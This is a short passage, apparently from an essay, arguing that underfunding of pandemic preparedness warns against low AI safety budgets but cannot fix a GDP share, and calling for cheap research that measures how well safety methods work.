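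Past shortfalls are therefore a reason to distrust low budgets for dangers that few people can see, including AI. They don't justify any particular share of GDP for AI safety, because the case for pandemic spending rests on measures with known costs and a danger with a known frequency. The costs of AI safety measures are only partly known, and the frequency of the danger is unknown. Research that measured how much specific safety methods reduce dangerous behaviour would provide some of the missing information, and it would cost very little compared with the sums in dispute.
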